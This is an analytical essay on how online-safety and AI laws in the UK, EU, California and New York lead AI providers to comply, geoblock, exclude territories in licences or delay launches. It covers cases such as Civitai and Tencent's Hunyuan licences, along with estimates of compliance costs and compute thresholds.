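In July 2025 Civitai announced that it would block the UK at 11:59pm UTC on the 24th, the night the Act's duties to protect children took effect. *Civitai Blocking Access to the United Kingdom*, a Slashdot post by Shakes Fist, reproduces the full notice. Civitai said it would have to complete two risk assessments, keep up continuing paperwork, check users' ages and moderate more content, including removing material that British law treats as extreme pornography. It expected this to take hundreds of hours of work and tens of thousands of dollars in legal fees, followed by a full-time legal team and more moderators. It also feared fines and criminal charges against its managers.

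The legal fees are plausible. In the government's cost model, a high-risk firm with 10 to 49 staff pays about £50,800 a year if it needs extra moderation and a first risk assessment. Civitai's count of over 3,000 pages of Ofcom guidance also matches the count in *UK*, a review of the Act's first two years by the law firm Linklaters.

Other parts of the notice overstate the danger. Civitai cited a £1.05 million fine on OnlyFans as proof that Ofcom was already enforcing the Act, but Ofcom imposed it under older rules for video-sharing platforms, because the company had given inaccurate information about its age checks. A finding by Ofcom that a service failed to protect children is not enough to make managers criminally liable. Prosecutors would also need, for example, a failure to obey Ofcom's formal decision or to answer its demands for information. Civitai also described the age checks as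 biometric, but Ofcom accepts other methods, such as credit card checks.

But Civitai had more reason than a gardening forum to expect trouble. It wrote that it had met the Home Office several times to defend its AI-generated content, so it could not expect to go unnoticed. 404 Media had also repeatedly shown that people used Civitai to make sexual images of others without their consent. When it tested a new filter on Civitai's image generator, the filter blocked sexual prompts about some celebrities but not others. OctoML, which supplied Civitai with computing power, ended the relationship in late 2023.

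IFTAS's *What Fediverse Service Providers Need to Know* (2025), written for people who run small, interconnected social media servers, calls compliance "both achievable and proportionate" for most community-run servers, particularly if they ban illegal material and are not meant for children. That may well be true of those servers, but Civitai allowed pornography and had a known problem with abusive images, so it faced many more duties.

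### The part that payment companies played

Civitai's notice doesn't mention a financial crisis that had begun months earlier. Civitai (2025) later disclosed that payment processors had told it in January to remove all adult content or lose card payments. In May, Civitai banned models that imitate real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported. Card payments still stopped on 23 May, two months before the UK block, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

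The number of users buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. The UK block may have caused some of that fall, but Civitai blamed the loss of card payments and described the period since May as "survival mode".

Losing card payments reduced the value of each British user (*v* in the earlier inequality) when new duties were raising the fixed cost of compliance (*F*). Civitai has not published its number of British buyers. If they made up 5% of buyers in April, there were about 1,475, and a $30,000 legal bill would come to about $20 per buyer. If the payment trouble then halved their number, the bill would come to about $41 per buyer. A company in better financial health might have paid the bill.

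Civitai's block thus resulted from the cost of compliance, the adult content that raised this cost, and the payment trouble that left less money to cover it. Ofcom had not announced an investigation into the site. The page that British visitors see directly mentions only the cost of compliance. It attributes the block to the legal and financial burden on "a team of our size", as quoted in a Privacy Guides forum thread, *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*. One member of the thread replied that trouble with the Act was no surprise for a site hosting non-consensual AI pornography.

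### Where Civitai stands now

Civitai has since built much of what a British version would need. In August 2025 it launched Civitai Green, a view of the site without adult content, and in October it made Green a separate platform that accepts credit cards. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a competitor's marketing page, reports that in April 2026 Civitai moved its mature content to a second address, civitai.red, where users can pay only in cryptocurrency. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes*, a collection of the company's weekly updates, supports the basic account by reporting that Civitai now checks listings on civitai.com for mature content.

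If the main site bans all users from posting pornography and the other content most harmful to children, it should no longer need highly effective age checks to keep children away from that content. But Civitai did not mention a return to the UK in its updates from 30 October to 20 November 2026, and the block is probably still in place. Civitai would still have to assess the risk of illegal content, and a model listed with harmless sample pictures can produce very different images on a user's own computer.

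The updates also weaken the idea that the company simply lacks capacity. In those weeks it launched a marketplace for commissioned work, branching stories that users write together and a new image search. Engineers can't do the legal work, but a company that can build these features could probably find time for a risk assessment if British users mattered enough to it. It built a second platform to regain card payments, which suggests it values those far more than the UK market.

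### Hosts that stayed

Hugging Face, one of the most widely used sites for sharing AI models, stayed open to British users. It too is a user-to-user service, because its users upload and discuss models and datasets.

Hugging Face's moderation is not obviously stricter than that of Civitai, which left the UK. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Civitai users re-uploaded more than 5,000 models of real people to Hugging Face after Civitai banned the models.

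Size and content are better explanations. Hugging Face is valued at several billion dollars, so it can pay lawyers, and many of its customers are businesses. It hosts well over a million models for purposes such as translation, speech recognition and scientific research, and the 5,000 are less than half a percent of them. A British university or software company may depend on the site for its daily work, which makes the UK more valuable to Hugging Face than to a host used mainly for making pictures. These reasons are inferences, since Hugging Face did not publish a cost comparison as Civitai did.

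404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a smaller rival of Civitai, "temporarily" restricted models for pornography and for imitating celebrities. A geoblock can be enough for Ofcom, but it would not have satisfied a payment processor's demand, because such a demand affects a site's income everywhere.

OpenAI, the largest chatbot provider, has also stayed. Its *The UK Online Safety Act*, last updated in July 2026, commits the company to complying with the Act and describes how it detects and acts on illegal content. OpenAI faces heavier duties in the EU, including an audit, but few companies would give up an audience as large as ChatGPT's to avoid one. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK online safety update* (2026), the European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act because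 it reaches at least 45 million people in the EU a month.

### Companion chatbots

Janitor AI's users create chatbot characters for other people to talk to, often for adult role play. The company explains in its *FAQ*, updated in August 2025, that it had to block UK IP addresses because it had not introduced age checks.

Janitor AI seems to have been caught unprepared. JikGuard's *Some game firms are struggling with the complexities* quotes a blog post in which Shep, a member of the Janitor AI team, admitted, "I completely botched understanding what this thing actually requires." The article also quotes an adviser named Wailes, who had seen several small and mid-sized companies misjudge the effort required and block the UK while they worked through the guidance.

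Janitor AI therefore withdrew because an adult chat service needs age checks and, through poor preparation, it had none when the deadline came. Such a block can be temporary, because the company can return once its checks work. It belongs in a count of withdrawals for August 2025, but in one for late 2026 only if it is still in place.

Ofcom investigated Novi's AI companion site, Joi, which is easy to mistake for another withdrawal. Ofcom opened the case on 15 January 2026, according to its *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026). MLex's *AI companion website Joi.com probed by UK regulator over age-verification duties* (2026) reports that the regulator was examining whether the site had effective age checks and whether Novi had kept a written assessment of children's access to it. Reed Smith recorded on 31 July that Ofcom had closed the case.

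Ofcom may close a case because the provider left, complied or had a good excuse. It closed its case on Duplanto after the company blocked the UK, but it dropped one against Trendio, which ran 11 pornography sites, because Trendio had taken steps in good faith to comply by the deadline. The closure of Joi's case therefore doesn't show on its own that Joi withdrew. Ofcom's *Investigation into Duplanto Ltd's compliance* (2025) gives the address of Duplanto's site as pornhaven.ai, so Duplanto may also be an AI case, but Ofcom describes the site only as an adult site.

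In the same month that Ofcom opened the Joi case, it began investigating the social network X over sexual images made with the chatbot Grok. X stayed in the UK but announced that it would stop Grok from producing pictures of real people in underwear or similar clothing in places where such pictures are illegal. This amounts to geoblocking a single feature, which is easier for a large company because it requires engineers who can vary a product by country and lawyers who can tell them where to do it.

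### Itai Tech and nudification

Early in 2025, Ofcom asked pornography services how they planned to introduce age checks. Many services, covering about 1,300 sites, agreed to add them, and a few blocked the UK. Itai Tech, which ran the nudification site Undress.cc, did not reply. Ofcom opened an investigation on 9 May, according to its *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply*, and the company blocked British users shortly afterwards.

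Ofcom (2025) fined Itai Tech £50,000 in November 2025 for the period when its site had no age checks, and a further £5,000 for not answering an information request. The £50,000 fine took into account the site's block on UK visitors. BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* confirmed that British visitors could not open the site. Itai Tech paid, unlike most providers Ofcom has fined.

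Itai Tech is the clearest example here of a company leaving under pressure from the regulator. It had ignored the duty to check users' ages and left only once it was under investigation. An age check would have cost more to set up than a geoblock, and few people may want to prove their identity to a site that makes fake nudes.

The geoblock probably improved safety more than complying with the age-check duty would have. An age check keeps children from seeing the site's output, but an adult who passes it can still upload a photograph of a colleague or classmate. The block also stopped British adults from using the tool, at least without a VPN, but it did not stop people abroad from uploading photographs of British people.

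| Service | What it offers | Response to the Act | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai | Image models and AI-generated pictures, including adult ones | Geoblocked in July 2025 | Cost, made worse by adult content and lost card payments |
| Janitor AI | Chatbot characters, often for adults | Geoblocked by August 2025 | No age checks ready |
| Undress.cc (Itai Tech) | Fake nudes | Geoblocked in 2025 | Ofcom's investigation |
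| Joi (Novi) | AI companions | Case closed in July 2026 | Not known to have left |
| Grok (X) | General chatbot in a social network | Restricted one feature by country | |
| Hugging Face | Models of every kind | Stayed | |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | General chatbot | Stayed | |

All the services that left offered adult content or sexual images, so safety law seems to have driven out AI services with risky products more than small AI services in general. The sample is tiny, though, and a small provider hosting harmless models that quietly blocked the UK would probably not have made the news.

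### Licences that exclude a territory

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The developer normally publishes the weights with a licence that sets out who may use them and how. The developer can withdraw from a territory by leaving it out of the licence, without running a website there or checking IP addresses.

Meta's Llama 3.2 release in September 2024 included two multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text. Meta's acceptable use policy withheld the rights to these models from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. The smaller text-only models carried no such restriction. Meta kept the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025, and it covered the whole family because every Llama 4 model is multimodal.

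The exclusion in Meta's Llama 4 licence depends on where the licensee is based, and it exempts the end users of finished products. A start-up in Lyon therefore cannot lawfully adapt Llama 4 and sell the result, while a competitor in Boston can, even to customers in Lyon. The restriction puts European developers at a disadvantage and gives European consumers very little protection.

When Meta first announced the policy in July 2024, it blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment in Europe. Its dispute at the time was mainly about privacy law and the use of Europeans' posts to train AI. Britain's privacy law was almost identical, yet Meta did not exclude the UK. This suggests that Meta was responding less to the written rules than to how it expected regulators to apply them. In the inequality, this would mean that *R*, the remaining legal risk, differed between the EU and the UK, while *F*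 was much the same.

Tencent, a Chinese technology company, uses a broader exclusion. Its licences for several Hunyuan models, including HunyuanVideo and Hunyuan-A13B, do not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and they forbid using the models' output there. A Canadian studio that made an advertisement with HunyuanVideo could breach the licence by showing it in Seoul, and a hobbyist in Leeds has no right to run the model, even for private use.

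Tencent does not explain in the licences why it chose these territories. The EU had passed its AI Act and South Korea was adopting an AI law, but the UK had no general AI law when Tencent wrote these terms, so avoiding AI laws cannot have been its only reason. Cost is an unlikely reason for such a wealthy company. Tencent gave the weights away and would have gained little direct income from British or Korean users, so even a small legal risk could outweigh the benefit of including them.

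Unlike Tencent, most leading Chinese developers released open models in 2025 under licences that exclude no territory. DeepSeek released R1, and Z.ai GLM-4.5, under the MIT licence, which lets anybody use the files for almost any purpose. Alibaba chose the similar Apache licence for its open Qwen3 models. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT licence that requires very large commercial users to display the model's name. These terms cover only those releases, however, and a developer can choose different ones for its next model, as Meta did when it added its European exclusion.

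European developers who could not use Llama 4 had good alternatives, many of them Chinese. Such alternatives limit the harm from any one exclusion. They also give companies less leverage over lawmakers, because a threat to withhold a model is weak when a rival gives away a comparable one.

### Why downloaded models escape a geoblock

When Civitai blocked British IP addresses, it stopped new visits to its site from those addresses, but models that British users had already downloaded kept working. A model's weights are files that a person can run on a suitable computer without an internet connection, and the host is not notified when they do.

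Copies also spread, because someone outside the blocked country can upload the file to another host, share it directly, or combine it with another model and publish the result under a new name. This happened quickly when Civitai banned models of real people. Civitai gave their creators a short period before removal, and 404 Media reports that users organised on the chat platform Discord to copy the models elsewhere. More than 5,000 ended up on Hugging Face. The models were still easy to obtain even though the main host had banned them worldwide, which is a stronger measure than a geoblock.

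A developer or host has more control over a model that runs on its own servers than over one that runs on users' computers. In July 2025 Stability AI, which created the image model Stable Diffusion, prohibited people from using its models to make sexually explicit content. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site would remove Stability AI's core models from its on-site generator. Civitai could do this within days, but nobody could remove the copies on users' own computers.

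A licence has a different weakness, because it restricts use without physically preventing it. To enforce one, the developer must discover the prohibited use, identify the user and be willing to sue. Courts have also not settled whether copyright protects model weights, since a computer calculates them during training. If it does not, the developer may have to rely on a contract, which generally binds only people who accepted its terms. Someone who received the file from a friend might not have accepted them.

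These restrictions therefore work best on organisations that could suffer for breaching them. A British bank will not build a service on HunyuanVideo, because its lawyers will read the licence and its auditors may ask about it. A student with a gaming computer may never open the licence, and someone prepared to make illegal images is unlikely to worry about breaching Tencent's terms.

A geoblock on a host still removes the search page and sample pictures that help people choose a model, and it cuts off anyone whose computer is too weak to run one at home. British users must also look elsewhere for new versions. The effect is strongest on casual users and fades as copies appear on other sites.

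### Large firms that delayed their European launches

Large technology companies also stay out of markets for legal reasons. Several of the world's largest launched AI products elsewhere months before offering them in the EU.

| Product | First wide release | EU release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | About 4 months |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | About 18 months |
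| OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode | September 2024 | October 2024 | About 4 weeks |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | About 5 months |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |

All five products eventually launched, although Meta's assistant at first handled only text. Google postponed Bard after the Irish data protection regulator complained that it had received too little information. Meta paused its plans in June 2024 when the same regulator objected to Meta training AI on people's public posts.

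OpenAI also withdrew a service that was already running, blocking ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority ordered it at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, after improving its privacy information, giving people a way to object to the use of their data for training, and adding an age question.

Civitai has now been gone for more than a year. The cost of compliance relative to the value of a country's users may explain why its absence has outlasted the delays at Google and OpenAI. Those companies can spread the cost of a privacy review over millions of European users, so they always expected to obey the law, and a delay gives them time to comply. A small provider whose users in a country are worth less than the cost of compliance has no reason to return unless the law or its own business changes.

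Apple blamed its delay on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that applies only to a handful of very large platforms and requires them, among other things, to let rivals' products work with their own. A small phone maker had no such duty and no reason to hold anything back. Duties that fall only on the largest firms can make them withhold products, just as duties that fall on everyone can drive out small services.

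Apple was also campaigning against that law, so its delays may have been partly meant to pressure the EU, much as Pornhub's restrictions were in Britain. Some features were delayed far longer than Apple Intelligence. iPhone Mirroring, which lets people control their phone from a Mac, reached other markets in September 2024 and was still missing from the EU at the end of 2025.

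## What the evidence predicts for AI regulation

The Online Safety Act imposes duties on every service and adds more for large or risky ones. The main AI laws, by contrast, mostly place their heaviest fixed costs on the firms that train the largest models. They usually measure a model's size by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act and ten times higher, at 10²⁶, in the California and New York laws.

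These thresholds are easier to judge as rough dollar amounts. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job uses perhaps 40% of that. At a rental price of $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million and 10²⁵ cost about $14 million. This fits a note by the business professor Ethan Mollick, reposted by Willison (2025). Mollick wrote that Anthropic had told him its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model used fewer than 10²⁶ operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

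### Where AI laws put their fixed costs

| Law | Size test for the heaviest duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | None; duties depend on use | €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches; the lower of the two for small firms |
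| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| UK power over AI services | None announced | Not yet set; the Online Safety Act's usual maximum is £18 million or 10% of revenue |

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's guidelines generally apply these duties to models trained with more than 10²³ operations, which takes about $140,000 of computing. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents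 and protect the model from theft.

Free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. A model with published weights does not count as open-source for this purpose if its licence limits who may use it commercially.

High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include AI for hiring, education and credit decisions. A five-person company that sells one has the same basic duties as a multinational, although the Act offers small firms simpler paperwork, priority access to official test schemes and lower maximum fines. The 2026 amendments extended some of this relief to somewhat larger firms, called "small mid-caps", according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*.

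Those amendments also delayed the high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. The new deadlines fall in 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the final text appeared on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). DLA Piper notes that the rules on general-purpose models remain in place. The general-purpose duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained its full enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

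California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses both compute and revenue to determine developers' duties. According to the California Department of Technology, a "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold, and a "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and only they face the law's fines.

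A California Assembly committee introduced the revenue test at $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". A later Assembly analysis shows that the bill's authors raised the threshold to $500 million and dropped independent audits in response to opposition.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. As signed, it covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. It also covered "distilled" models, which are smaller models that learn from a larger model's output, if they cost over $5 million (JD Supra). Amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026) and cut the maximum penalties by 90% (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will pay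 an assessment that funds oversight, and academic research is exempt (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

Illinois now has a frontier AI law too, and California may soon require more. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the governor had revived parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed. In November his office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

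In Britain, the ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) said the Online Safety Act covers chatbots unevenly and proposed a power to extend it to unregulated ones by regulation. Parliament granted that power in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law at the end of April 2026. According to Parallel Parliament's record, the government told MPs it wanted to cover "all unregulated AI chatbots", which suggests no exemption for small ones.

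Baroness Kidron, who had proposed more detailed duties, complained that the "very broad power is not matched by substance" (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)). In *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, Yan (2026) reported experts' concern that ministers could greatly expand the Act with only a yes-or-no vote in Parliament. In November 2026, Smith said that bringing AI services into scope in their own right was still a plan. A small chatbot provider therefore cannot yet estimate its fixed cost of compliance.

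### What the AI Act is supposed to cost

The best-known cost estimates date from 2021 and cover only high-risk systems, because the Commission's original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The Commission expected the provider of an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. The study behind its assessment also estimated that a quality management system, the written procedures a provider needs, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to build from scratch and about €71,400 a year to maintain.

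The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, drew a much more alarming conclusion from the same study. It predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and that a small firm with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. The €400,000 figure matches the cost of the most expensive quality management system plus one year's upkeep.

Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the study, replied that the think tank had misread it. The highest costs applied only to high-risk systems, and only to firms that were not already doing any of the required work. The researchers expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. If a tenth of AI spending went on such systems, the €31 billion would fall to about €3 billion.

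The researchers were right about the total, but the think tank made a valid point about some small firms. A medical device maker already has a quality management system, while a new software company may well have none. The government's estimates for the Online Safety Act had the same problem, since officials assumed most firms had already assessed their risks. ACT (2026), a trade association for small technology companies, told the Commission that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for its members, and says the 2026 amendments address several of their concerns.

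These are all forecasts. The high-risk duties have not started, so nobody has been able to measure what they cost in practice.

### A volunteer who hosts fine-tuned models

In the exit inequality, complying is worth *Nv − Nc − F − R*, withdrawing is worth *−G* and ignoring the law is worth *Nv − P*. Which option is worth most to an AI provider depends heavily on the law involved.

Suppose a volunteer in Canada runs a download site for image models that hobbyists have fine-tuned, meaning trained a little further to produce a particular style. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the extra training takes more than a third of the original model's compute. For the smallest general-purpose model, that is about 3.3 × 10²² operations. A good gaming graphics card performs roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ operations in ten hours, so a hobbyist would have to run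 it for about 20 years to pass that threshold.

Hosting a model adds little to the volunteer's obligations. The guidelines treat whoever uploads a model, not the site that stores it, as its provider. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law excludes companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models. California's definition has the same effect. *F* is close to zero under all three laws, so a geoblock would gain the volunteer nothing.

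The Online Safety Act does apply if users can upload models. If the site has 100 British users, each worth £20 to the volunteer over ten years, their total value of £2,000 is less than the £4,590 that compliance would cost a low-risk micro firm, based on the government's figures. The volunteer would therefore do better to geoblock than to comply. Ignoring the law may be better still for the volunteer. A volunteer with £300,000, and the attitude to risk assumed earlier, would prefer the geoblock to ignoring the law only if they thought the chance of a ruinous fine was at least about 1 in 690.

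That would be far too pessimistic for a site full of landscape styles, but less so for one that hosts models for making sexual images. Ofcom looks for such services, and Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) reports that Britain has created offences covering generators of intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which apply to individuals as well as companies.

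The evidence suggests that small foreign hosts of adult models will geoblock the UK, that most of the harmless hosts will carry on as before, and that hardly any will block the EU, California or New York because of an AI law. A researcher could test this in 2027 by using connections in each place to visit a random sample of small model hosts. If blocks citing the AI Act were about as common as blocks of UK visitors, the prediction would be wrong.

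### A start-up that builds on another firm's model

A 20-person company in Toronto adapts an open model to rank job applicants and has a turnover of €2 million a year. Many start-ups build on open models. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) mentions two American ones, Thinking Machines and Cursor, that used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. The Toronto company is not a frontier developer under California or New York law, because it did not use 10²⁶ operations itself. But the AI Act covers it, because the law applies to firms anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, as Cooley notes, and hiring is a high-risk use.

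Suppose the company earns €5,000 a year from each European customer after the cost of serving them, or €25,000 over five years. The Commission's highest estimate for compliance and verification is €14,500, so one customer would be enough to justify staying. If the company has to build the most expensive quality management system and maintain it for five years, that would cost €687,000 and the company would need 28 customers. Whether a start-up with ten European customers would stay therefore depends on which cost estimate is right.

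Ignoring the law is less attractive for an AI supplier than for a forum. The fine for most breaches would be at most €60,000 (3% of turnover), because the lower of the two maximums applies to small firms. But European employers have their own duties when they use high-risk AI and are likely to ask suppliers for proof of compliance, so a company without it would lose customers before a regulator contacted it.

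The start-up could also leave the ranking tool out of its European product, selling only interview scheduling there, and keep the tool for other markets. Start-ups with few European customers will probably do this or launch late, while those with dozens will comply. Nobody can test this prediction until the high-risk deadlines arrive. If start-ups with only a handful of European customers then comply as often as those with dozens, the prediction will have failed and the lower cost estimates will look more accurate.

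More providers could leave the UK if ministers extend the Online Safety Act to chatbot providers of any size. A foreign start-up offering a one-to-one chatbot would then have to carry out risk assessments for a country that might supply 3% of its users. The inequality predicts that many such start-ups would geoblock the UK and that far fewer would block the EU, where the provider of a simple chatbot mainly has to tell people that they are dealing with AI and mark what it generates. Similar rates of withdrawal from both would count against the prediction.

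### A frontier laboratory

The largest AI developers have far more at stake in each market than small providers do. Suppose a developer employs 100 people on European compliance at $500,000 each, or $50 million a year. If it earns $50 a year from each European subscriber after the cost of answering their questions, it needs one million subscribers to cover the compliance cost. At least 45 million people in the EU use ChatGPT each month, though many pay nothing.

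The EU's fines also matter, since a company with $20 billion in turnover could pay up to $600 million under the rules for general-purpose models. A first violation in New York costs at most $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest firm that counts as large, which alone would hardly persuade a laboratory to obey. The leading American laboratories will probably comply mainly because they already publish safety frameworks, so the additional cost is small. Those based in California also cannot escape the state's law by blocking its residents.

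Frontier laboratories will therefore probably comply everywhere but launch some products late in Europe. This prediction would be false if a leading laboratory kept its main paid product out of the EU for more than a year because of the AI Act.

A developer that releases its model's weights for free has little to lose by excluding a territory in the licence, as Tencent did. The AI Act makes such exclusions more likely for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, because its open-source exemption no longer applies to them.

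Training compute may explain why most leading Chinese developers had no exclusions in 2025. A standard estimate of a model's training compute is six times its active parameters times the number of training tokens, or word fragments. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The figure for the base model of DeepSeek's R1 is slightly higher, but both are well below the systemic-risk threshold.

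By the same approximation, the Llama 4 models that Meta released also fall below 10²⁵ FLOP, at least if the larger model they were distilled from is not counted. The threshold alone therefore does not explain Meta's European exclusion well. But if the inequality is right, such exclusions should become more common among open models above the threshold. A series of such models released under unrestricted licences would disprove this prediction, and some newer open models may already be large enough to test it.

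### Do the rules favour incumbents?

Anthropic has circulated a draft federal AI bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. David Sacks, an investor who advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote in October 2026 that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). The next month he said that the threshold was about 100 times below the leading models and that the costs could give better-funded laboratories an edge (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)).

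Supporters of frontier laws reply that the thresholds are meant to spare small developers. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes SB 53 as focused on well-resourced companies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, although the think tank usually favours free markets.

The texts of the California and New York laws mostly support the second view. A start-up would have to spend about $140 million on a single model to count as even an ordinary frontier developer, and few small firms do. One that did would still avoid the heaviest duties if its revenue were under $500 million.

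Sacks's objection fits the AI Act much better. A start-up that raises $50 million could afford a $14 million training run, cross the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations and owe the same systemic-risk duties as Google, whatever its revenue. The Act's lower maximum fines for small firms don't apply to providers of general-purpose models, so the start-up could be fined up to €15 million, which is more than it spent on the training run.

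The word "eventually" in Sacks's argument also matters because computing may get cheaper. If its price halved every two and a half years, a 10²⁵-FLOP training run would cost about $3.5 million in five years. Orrick warned of similar "scope creep" in California, where officials must review the definitions every year but only legislators can change them. The Commission can raise the EU threshold itself and can accept a provider's argument that its model poses no systemic risk, but neither power helps a start-up that has to plan before the Commission acts.

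Differences between laws add another fixed cost. Michigan's proposed test, for instance, counts spending but not compute. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that compliance would become more complicated if five or ten more states adopted their own definitions. A laboratory can hire someone to track the differences more easily than a start-up can.

Some safety advocates have the opposite complaint about Anthropic's draft. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft requires too little of the company, could forestall stronger laws and puts business interests first. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company will revise the draft. Sacks and Hashim could both be right, because a law can impose modest costs on many small firms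 and still require little of the largest.

Rules can also favour big suppliers without binding small ones. After GDPR, websites dropped small technology vendors more readily than large ones. A start-up preparing a high-risk system will need documentation about the underlying model, which the AI Act does not require open-source developers to provide. Some start-ups will choose an established commercial supplier for that reason alone. If high-risk products shifted towards such suppliers in the EU but not elsewhere, that would be good evidence that the law had caused the change.

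### Whether compute still sorts firms by size

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This complicates regulation based on compute thresholds. Kaplan added that outside estimates had usually been too high. The LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes the statement that many used "considerably less", and reports a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training.

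Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer. A commenter in the thread pointed out that the statement doesn't rule out its largest models having exceeded the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and one such model is enough under SB 53. But the duty to publish a report applies to each new frontier model, so Anthropic could release a model below the threshold that was among the best in the world without having to publish a report on it under the California law. A rival that never crossed the threshold would have no duties under the law, however high its revenue.

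A developer that crosses 10²⁶ operations must have a great deal of money, but one that stays below that threshold may now be large or have a powerful model. Compute will become a less reliable test as training methods improve. The same commenter guessed that one leading Claude model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three. If so, a developer could now match that model with about 10²⁶ operations. These figures are guesses, but they illustrate how the compute needed for a powerful model can drop below a fixed threshold within a year or so.

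The EU's lower threshold should cover more of these models, and the Commission can also designate a model below it based on, for example, its abilities or number of business users. Lowering California's compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations would cover them too. Keeping the revenue test would spare start-ups the heaviest duties, which would address much of Sacks's objection.

A newer proposal ranks laboratories instead of setting a compute threshold. A California bill introduced in December 2026 would limit how much of their computing power the five fastest-moving laboratories can devote to AI that improves itself, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Because it covers only five laboratories, it could not apply to hundreds of start-ups. But a very small laboratory with one brilliant method could rank in the top five, and the sixth-ranked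 laboratory would be exempt however dangerous its models were.

### Compute and capital as rival causes

AI development was already concentrated in a few companies before SB 53 took effect less than a year ago, and the RAISE Act has not taken effect yet, so neither law can explain the concentration. The cost of computing is a much better explanation.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million. At $30,000 each, a million H100s would cost $30 billion. The hypothetical laboratory's $50 million compliance department would cost about 0.17% of that each year. Even a department ten times as expensive would be a minor obstacle for anyone who could afford the chips.

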